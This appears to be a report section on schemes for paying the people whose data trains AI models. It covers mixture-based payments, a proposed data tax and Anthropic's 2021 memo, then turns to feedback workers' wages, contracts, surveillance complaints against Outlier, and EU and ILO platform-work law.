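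The value of a source's last token can be a poor guide to the source's total contribution. Suppose medical texts add five points of value for each percentage point of the mixture up to 4%, and nothing beyond that, while web pages add one point per percentage point. The best mixture is 4% medical texts and 96% web pages. The medical texts supply 20 of the model's 116 points of value, or about 17%, but their authors get only 4% of the money. Authors whose work a model can learn from quickly would lose the most.

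Real mixtures can be very lopsided. If the $30 million fund were split in proportion to Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, web pages from Common Crawl would earn $22.8 million, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks would earn $12,000 combined. The mixture can't show whether Wikipedia is worth that little to the model or just has much less text.

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* found that developers can repeat a scarce source 15 to 20 times in training if they mix it with other data. The best number of repetitions depends on the amount of scarce data, the available compute and the size of the model, so the same archive could earn a different amount from the next model. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) says each repetition is worth less than the one before, so a page that the model sees 20 times contributes less than 20 fresh pages of the same quality. The paper also criticizes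 scaling laws for valuing data only by its size and ignoring what is unique in each record. Those laws predict a model's loss, so someone would still have to decide how much revenue an improvement in loss is worth.

Sources also interact. Adding code to the training data can improve a model's mathematical reasoning, while some other combinations make the model worse. Developers can account for this when they choose a mixture, but the percentage of each source in the mixture doesn't show how to divide credit for what two sources achieve together. If code makes mathematics textbooks more useful, some of the textbooks' value depends on the code. Separating their contributions would require training models on each source alone and on both together, or at least estimating the results with formulas.

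The pretraining mixture leaves out people who contribute later, including feedback workers. Preference labels and expert-written problems make up very little of the text, and the model itself generates much of what it trains on in the last stages. A developer could calculate a separate mixture for each stage, but would still have to decide how much of the model's value came from each stage.

The developer also chooses the weights wᵢ. A company that wants to sell coding tools will give more weight to code, so programmers will earn more. That may be acceptable, since buyers in any market pay for what they want. But once payments depend on the mixture, a company can save money by replacing licensed books with public-domain ones or synthetic text. Few developers publish their mixtures, so contributors would need an auditor to check that the company had paid according to the mixture it used.

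RadicalxChange argues that the method would direct money to data that measurably improves a model, without paying everyone tiny amounts or giving big publishers a windfall. The method's main strength is more modest than that, because its percentages are exact records of how a developer trained its model and require no retraining. Publishers and developers could reasonably adopt the percentages as a convention for dividing a license fund among broad categories, as long as they don't mistake them for measurements of influence. The money for books would still need to reach individual authors, perhaps through equal payments for each work.

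### A tax that companies can reduce with evidence

Under most payment schemes, contributors such as novelists get nothing if nobody can show that their work affected a model. In June 2026, Vincent proposed a tax that puts the burden of proof on the company instead. A highly capable, profitable AI system is presumed to owe part of its value to common data, such as Wikipedia, public web pages, open-source code and users' activity. The company pays tax on that part unless it can show that its model's abilities came from data it acquired fairly.

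In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year in rents, meaning profits beyond what is needed to keep the company in the business. The law presumes that half of this, $5 billion, came from common data. If the company can document that half of the data contribution behind the model's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. At an illustrative 20% tax rate, that would cut the bill from $1 billion to $500 million. Vincent chose the 50% presumption as a placeholder, partly because it matches the share in Sanders's plan.

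The company would list its data sources, state how it acquired each one, and supply records to prove it. It would also report how much it used each source, including repetitions and the training stage. It would run experiments that remove sources or change the mixture, to show that the documented data affected the abilities in question. Independent auditors would review the evidence, public tax authorities would set the rules, and courts or tribunals would settle disputes. The company would need more evidence to get the same reduction for a more capable model.

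The tax requires attribution only for large groups of data, which is more realistic than scoring individuals. It also gives companies a reason to keep provenance records from the start and to publish research on where abilities come from. A company that prefers common data can still use it and pay the tax. The money could go to a public fund, so no one would have to divide it among authors.

Overlapping data would still complicate the experiments. Suppose a company trains on Wikipedia and on a licensed encyclopedia that covers the same facts. It removes Wikipedia, finds that the model does just as well, and says that it doesn't depend on common data. An auditor could remove the licensed encyclopedia instead and conclude that the license contributed nothing. Both results would be accurate, so the rules would need to specify how to share credit for overlapping sources before companies chose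 their experiments.

A company would also have a motive to exaggerate the effect of its licensed data, whereas a platform that pays royalties has a motive to understate it. If the same estimates determined both the tax reduction and the royalties owed to suppliers, the two motives would partly offset each other. Otherwise, a company might license a cheap dataset mainly to claim a large reduction. Vincent would scrutinize licenses between related companies more closely, and would require that obligations attached to models and data also apply to synthetic data produced from them.

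Small developers may find the paperwork hardest. A.B. 412, a California bill, would make developers identify the copyrighted works they train on. In objections published by Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says much of the necessary information doesn't exist. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of protected works, and some owners register software without revealing the code. The foundation expects the requirement to strengthen the largest AI companies. Vincent's plan is easier to comply with because a company without the records can pay the default tax. But a small company might then pay tax on data that a larger rival could afford to document, so Vincent wants special treatment for small, nonprofit and public-interest uses.

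He also acknowledges that capability is hard to measure, that companies might capture the auditors, and that attribution will always be imperfect because a model's abilities also come from computing, algorithms and design. He would prefer a single global fund, since the common data comes from everywhere, but considers linked national or regional funds more realistic. These could pass part of their revenue on to international projects, though even that would require governments to spend tax revenue on people abroad.

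### Anthropic's 2021 memo

The most demanding proposal is a 2021 Anthropic memo, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", which became public as an exhibit in Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by authors. According to RadicalxChange, the memo suggested treating a trained model as a kind of company in which the people who produced its data hold shares in proportion to their contributions. Developers would grant these shares voluntarily at first, and the practice would later become a norm and then a legal right.

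Accounts of who wrote the memo conflict. In *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, from March 2026, RadicalxChange credits Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In its later essay, it says the author is unknown but that margin notes show Amodei, co-founder Chris Olah and researcher Andy Jones took the idea seriously. Weyl and Castro Fernandez refer more loosely to documents from Olah and Amodei.

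The memo's author expected that without such a plan, AI companies would become less popular but keep taking data, creators would try to restrict access to their work, and governments would crack down on AI in general. Shares were supposed to be harder to take away than a basic income, which lasts only while politicians support it. Amodei commented that the industry might reach this arrangement anyway, but "not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony". He hoped to avoid that by proposing the final settlement at the start.

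RadicalxChange says no AI company has built such a system or publicly proposed one, and blames competition. A company that gives away part of its model is at a disadvantage against rivals that train on the same material for free. A law that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage, but the plan would still need a way to measure each person's contribution. Weyl and Castro Fernandez's mixture method could assign shares to categories of contributors. The company would then have to divide each category's share equally, by amount of text, or by influence scores, which are still too noisy for this purpose.

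In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each eligible book, to settle the Bartz claims over pirated copies it had downloaded. The amount for each book didn't depend on what the book had contributed to a model. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use.

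## What the payment schemes would mean for human feedback workers

Feedback workers were paid for their data because they were hired to produce it, unlike most people who wrote the web pages that developers collected. A royalty or dividend would therefore either add to their wage or replace part of it. Whether it would help a worker depends on how high the wage is, how much of the working week it covers, and what the worker had to sign to get it.

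### From a few dollars a day to $400 an hour

Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Writers earn less, and the work can stop at any time. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a former content marketer, given the pseudonym Katya. After losing her work to ChatGPT, she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, which led her to Mercor. Her job was to write sample requests, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. She was saving for the first and last months' rent on an apartment when the project paused, two days after she started. A few days later, a supervisor announced that it was over.

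Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* has figures for more ordinary jobs in the United States. The union's Alphabet branch and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The term is broader than "feedback workers" and includes people who rate Google's search results. Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. The sample is small, and an organization that campaigns for these workers helped collect the data, so the percentages may not represent the whole workforce.

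Two thirds of the respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they got paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

Unpaid training lowers workers' real hourly pay further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers in five countries said Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, mostly didn't pay them for training and meetings. Counting all the unpaid time, one worker in Portugal estimated earning around $4 an hour, and one in the United States estimated less than $5. These are individual estimates, but they are far below the rates that attract people to the platform.

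Workers in Kenya often earn only a few dollars a day, Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The report is based on interviews in Nairobi, many with people connected to the Data Labelers Association, not a survey. The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labeling pornography for an AI company and then work a second job writing the messages of supposed AI companions. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, attributes the concentration of data work in poorer countries to high youth unemployment, few other jobs and weak regulation. These conditions make it hard for workers to refuse a bad offer.

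### What workers sign

Before Katya could start, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software. Nobody told her whose model she was training, and managers referred to the customer only as "the client". She was offered her next project by email, with instructions to sign the contract and join an onboarding call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

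Pay can also change after a worker has signed up. Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker, sued Scale AI in California, alleging that the company promised $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce payments (New England Biz Law Update, *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification*, 2025).

Contracts for commissioned work commonly assign all rights to the client. A feedback worker who signs one has nothing left to license once she submits a task, whereas a novelist can refuse to license a finished book. Removing the clause might not help her much, because choosing between two answers is probably too slight a contribution to qualify for copyright. An expert who writes a long rubric has a stronger claim to copyright, so she gives up more by signing.

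Secrecy clauses make it harder to improve any of these terms. A worker who can't say what she did can't compare pay with people on similar projects, show the work to her next employer, or describe a dangerous assignment to a union. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) attributes the terms to the large technology companies, although workers usually deal only with a vendor. If that is right, a union that bargains only with the vendor may be talking to a company with little freedom to offer more.

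### Which demands need attribution

The Data Labelers Association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. The American survey's organizers want workers to be free to organize and bargain without fear of breaking such agreements. These demands could be met without tracing a model's behavior to the people who contributed data.

| Demand | Evidence it requires | Does it need influence scores? |
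|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | Hours worked and money received | No |
| Pay for waiting and training | Times when the worker had to be available | No |
| Health protection | What kind of material the tasks contain | No |
| Employee status | How much the company controls the work | No |
| Collective bargaining | Who belongs to the group | No |
| Credit for helping to make a model | Provenance record | No |
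| Residual for each reuse of a dataset | Provenance record and a list of training runs | No |
| Residual that depends on effect on the model | Provenance record and influence scores | Yes |
| Challenge to a quality score | The disputed labels, the instructions and the time allowed | Only if the company used them |

A residual is an additional payment for reusing someone's work. A developer could pay labelers residuals whenever it trains a new model on an old set of preference labels. It would need to know whose labels are in the set and how many times it has used them, but not how much each label changed the model.

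Crediting workers requires even less information about their contributions than paying them does. A developer could list the people who wrote its medical problems, as film credits list a crew. Some workers would value this as proof of experience, while others, especially those who judged violent or sexual material, might prefer to stay anonymous. The developer would need to ask workers whether they wanted to be named, and relax the secrecy clause for those who said yes.

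Challenges to a quality score are more urgent, because a low score can end a worker's income. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The survey wasn't specifically about feedback work, but its results are consistent with the earlier calculation, in which most of the workers a test flagged were careful.

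To defend herself, a worker needs to know the disputed labels, the instructions and the time limit. In the American survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. A provenance record that includes the time limit could show that a bad label came from a rushed schedule. If the company used influence scores against her, she also needs to know how it calculated them and how often they are wrong.

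### The law in December 2026

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses several of the demands that don't require attribution. It covers people who get their work through digital platforms, and gave member states until December 2, 2026 to write its rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). As of November 30, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's December 1 article.

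Under the directive, a person whose work a platform controls counts as an employee unless the company proves otherwise. A feedback worker could cite compulsory monitoring software, detailed instructions and time limits for each task as evidence of control. The company might reply that she chooses her own hours and can decline any project. The presumption helps her because the company has most of the records and would have to produce them.

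Platforms must also explain how automated systems judge workers, and only a person may decide to suspend or dismiss them. Workers get a private channel to talk to one another, and platforms must consult their representatives before changing these systems. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that workers can contest decisions that affect their working conditions. A feedback worker could use these rules to find out whether she lost work because of an influence score. In countries that missed the deadline, though, she generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until the national parliament passes a law.

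Other European law already limits automated management. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. A vendor that cut off feedback workers in Europe solely because of an influence score would also risk a fine.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a global treaty on platform work on June 12, 2026. Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work* reports a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The treaty covers online work and the self-employed, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs the treaty addresses.

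The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) protects workers' pay less strongly than their access to information. Countries that ratify it must guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who are employees, but need only consider doing so for other platform workers. All platform workers could request a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm them, and a review if the platform withholds money or closes their account. They could also ask to see, correct or erase the personal data the platform holds about them. A feedback worker could use that right to get a copy of her own labels if her country's law treats them as personal data.

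The treaty requires prompt and full payment of whatever a contract or collective agreement makes due, so a union that negotiated a residual could use the treaty to demand payment. The treaty doesn't itself give workers a share of a model's revenue. Governments may exempt limited categories of platforms or workers where they raise special problems. The definition of a platform also covers only companies that use automated decision-making to organize work, so a small vendor whose managers assign every task by hand might fall outside it.

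The treaty doesn't bind any country yet. It takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it, so it can't come into force before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

In the United States, workers have mostly turned to the courts. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle McKinney's class action, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The case concerned misclassification, or treating employees as independent contractors, which denies them protections such as the minimum wage. A settlement gives workers money without deciding whether they were employees, so other vendors aren't bound to change their contracts. Dzieza's *Another AI data annotation company gets sued* reports that the same lawyers sued Scale's competitor Surge AI over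 misclassification and unpaid training.

Mercor faces a proposed class action filed in Texas in May 2026. The company asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). Arbitration is private, and bringing a claim alone may cost a worker more than the unpaid wages. Workers can't count on the federal government to bring the case for them either. The Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale AI in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF.

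### One worker under each scheme

The table shows what two workers would gain in a year. The first is an American with the survey's median pay and hours, who earns $22,620 for 1,508 paid hours a year. The second is an invented worker in Nairobi who earns $5 a day for 250 eight-hour days, or $1,250 a year. Her daily pay is consistent with Koebler's "a few dollars a day".

| Scheme | American worker | Nairobi worker |
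|---|---|---|
| One dollar more an hour | $1,508 | $2,000 |
| Usual pay for three hours of waiting a week | $2,340 | About $94 |
| Equal share of a $100 million pool for 100,000 workers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Residual of 5% of a year's pay, for one reuse of the data | $1,131 | $62.50 |
| US national dividend of $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The American worker would gain most from being paid for waiting time, and this change needs the least research. An equal share of the pool would give the Nairobi worker 80% of her annual pay. Schemes that pay a percentage of existing wages do little for her because the payments are as unequal as the wages.

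For someone who works 1,000 hours a year, an equal share of the pool is worth only as much as a raise of one dollar an hour. The pool also costs the payer the same as the raise if the 100,000 workers average 1,000 hours each. The raise would come with every paycheck and reward longer hours, while the equal share would come once a year and give Katya as much for her two days as someone who had worked all year. Dividing the pool by hours worked would fix that, but each worker would then get the same amount as from the raise.

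How much each person receives depends on how many people qualify as well as on the size of the pool. Outlier alone has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Divided among 900,000 people, $100 million comes to about $111 each.

A vendor could also offset the payments by lowering wages. If it knows that every worker will receive $1,000 from a pool, it can offer a dollar less an hour and may still fill its projects. Workers with enough bargaining power to prevent that could probably have won a raise of a dollar an hour instead. The pool has a clearer advantage over a raise for people who no longer do the work, because a raise would not reach them.

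A royalty would be riskier. Suppose the American worker's employer converts $5,000 of her pay into a royalty that averages $5,000 a year. In a year when the royalty pays half its average, she loses $2,500, or almost six weeks' pay. In the survey, 86% of workers already worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. The formula for music royalties given earlier gives a lower rate for people who can't afford financial risk and for noisy scores, and both conditions apply here. With 100,000 workers, an average worker's share of the labels would be a thousandth of a percent, so random variation between training runs could easily hide her contribution.

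A fixed license fee would usually go to whoever owns the rights, and by the time the data is licensed, that is the vendor or the developer. Workers could get a fee only by negotiating it into their original contract, where it would be hard to distinguish from a higher wage.

### Who would be left out

A national dividend, such as the one in Senator Sanders's bill, would leave out the worker in Nairobi as well as the novelist in Lagos. A government can reasonably spend its tax revenue at home, but it shouldn't describe the dividend as payment to the people who trained the models, because so many of them live abroad.

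A fund run by developers or vendors could pay people abroad, but it would first have to find them. Many workers reach a developer through a chain of contractors, and each contractor may know only the next one. The ILO treaty directs governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, which could help settle who has to keep the list of workers and who has to pay.

Even an accurate list of accounts may not show who did the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found a black market in European accounts for AI training platforms. Workers in countries with few well-paid tasks can buy these accounts to get better work. The pool would then pay the named account holder, and the worker who made the judgments would get nothing or have to trust the seller to pass the money on. Strict identity checks would discourage this, but they would also shut some workers out of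 the better-paid tasks.

### Whether the wage settles the claim

One can seriously argue that feedback workers have no further claim once they've received their wages. A worker knows her hourly wage in advance and keeps it even if the developer throws away her labels or the model fails. Since the developer bears the losses, it seems fair that it should also keep the gains. Similarly, a carpenter doesn't get a share of the profit when the owner sells the house. Novelists are in a different position because they wrote their books for readers, and developers then used the books for something else without asking. Moreover, on Coyne's extension model, most of the credit for a feedback worker's labels belongs to whoever wrote her instructions.

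Film and television show that a wage needn't be the last payment. American actors and screenwriters also receive residuals when a studio reuses their work, because their unions negotiated for both. Residuals follow agreed rules about reuse, so nobody has to estimate how much one scene added to a film's earnings. Feedback workers could ask for the same thing, since developers can train several models on one set of labels. The comparison doesn't show that feedback workers are owed more, however. Actors won residuals partly because studios couldn't easily replace them, and a vendor that can recruit from 900,000 freelancers is under much less pressure to agree to them.

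Another reply is that a wage settles a claim only if the bargain was fair and the worker got the money. Someone who spends eight unpaid hours a week waiting, or who signed up for $25 an hour and received less, hasn't sold that time at an agreed price. This is a strong objection to present conditions, but it supports back pay, enforcement and collective bargaining rather than a royalty, which wouldn't compensate workers for the unpaid hours.

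The hardest case is work that helps eliminate the worker's own job. In the American survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. An hourly rate for work done today may not cover the loss of work next year. An attorney who can earn a living elsewhere can demand a rate that covers this risk, and $400 an hour may well be enough. Katya did not have that choice. If she had refused, Mercor could have hired another writer, and the model would have learned to write copy anyway.

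Workers could charge for that loss only as a group, by refusing to do the work unless the developer also paid for retraining or severance. These payments would depend on who lost work, so allocating them would require employment records but not influence scores. They would also leave out copywriters who lost their jobs but never trained a model.

### Attribution as evidence in bargaining

A union might still want attribution to show how much its members' work is worth. The developer could train a reward model with and without a whole team's labels and compare the results, so the union wouldn't need a score for each person. If the language model became clearly less helpful without the team's labels, the union would have good evidence against the claim that the work is unskilled.

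The result wouldn't set the wage, though, because a developer also considers what a replacement would cost. Suppose a team's labels bring in an extra $2 million. If an AI judge could produce labels that bring in $1.9 million and cost $50,000, the developer would net $1.85 million by using it. The developer would therefore pay the team at most $150,000, even if everyone agreed that the team's labels were worth $2 million. An influence score estimates what the model would lose if the labels were removed and not replaced, so it can greatly overstate the team's bargaining power.

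Scores for individuals are more likely to help the employer. A manager could use them to decide who gets the next project, to lower the pay of workers with low scores, or to tell team members that a few people do most of the useful work. The scores would also make it easier to punish organizers and give a technical measure as the reason. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully gave couriers less access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been sick or on strike. A feedback worker's score could similarly fall if, for example, she supplied fewer labels because she took part in a strike.

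Workers could reduce this danger by agreeing to publish results only for groups, while letting each person see her own record. An independent trustee could hold the key linking labels to names, as suggested earlier for payments. The trustee would also have to withhold results for very small groups, since a score for a team of two reveals nearly as much as two individual scores.

### Surveillance and the complaints against Outlier

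Some platforms already collect far more personal data than attribution would need. On October 27, 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI over Outlier, in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. Noyb says the company collects huge amounts of personal data and makes workers undergo invasive biometric checks before they can earn money, in breach of European data-protection law.

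Noyb's five complaints against Scale AI allege that as many as 19 trackers monitor people while they work and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, adds that the Paris research group DiPLab found the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. Workers must also send identity documents and video of their faces to an outside company, Persona. Rijo's *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (2026) reports noyb's allegation that advertising pixels from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran on the platform while people did their tasks.

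Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). No regulator has found that the company broke the law. Its argument that contributors agreed may be hard to defend, because European law requires consent to be freely given, and a worker who refuses loses access to the job.

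A vendor has legitimate reasons to check who it is paying, whether accounts have changed hands and whether workers are pasting their tasks into a chatbot. But neither payment nor attribution requires an advertising pixel or a replay of a worker's mouse movements. Attribution needs only the training data and a provenance record that includes the worker's number, instructions and time limit. A contract could list these items and forbid the vendor to collect anything else in the name of attribution.

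Storing less would also limit the damage from a leak. Katherine Bindley (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Mercor faced at least seven class actions within weeks of a data breach at a third party. A royalty scheme would require vendors to keep workers' identities and bank details, so a breach could expose more data.

noyb also asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks. For most workers this may be the most valuable part of the case. Someone who suddenly stops receiving tasks would like to know whether the reason was her quality score, her location or simply a lack of work, and she could use the answer even if nobody ever computed her influence on a model.

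### Replacement by AI feedback

Paying more for human labels makes AI labels more attractive to developers. An extra dollar an hour would raise the cost of a worker who earns $15 an hour by about 7%. It would raise the cost of the Nairobi worker, who earns about 63 cents an hour, by about 160%, and a developer might respond by moving the work to a model. AI preference labels are already good enough to make that realistic.

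This is a reason to consider how many jobs a raise would eliminate, but it applies equally to a pool, a residual or health insurance if the cost rises with the number of workers. A tax on a developer's profits would avoid the problem, because the developer would owe the same amount whether people or models supplied the labels. A government could spend the proceeds on health care or retraining for feedback workers, including those who had already lost their jobs.

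Residuals for reuse would give developers an incentive to replace workers' labels with an AI judge's. A developer could pay people for one set of labels, train a judge to imitate their choices, and use it to label everything afterwards. The developer would owe no residuals because it would never reuse the original file. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover labels from any judge that learned from the workers' choices, and the developer's provenance records would have to name the data that trained each judge.
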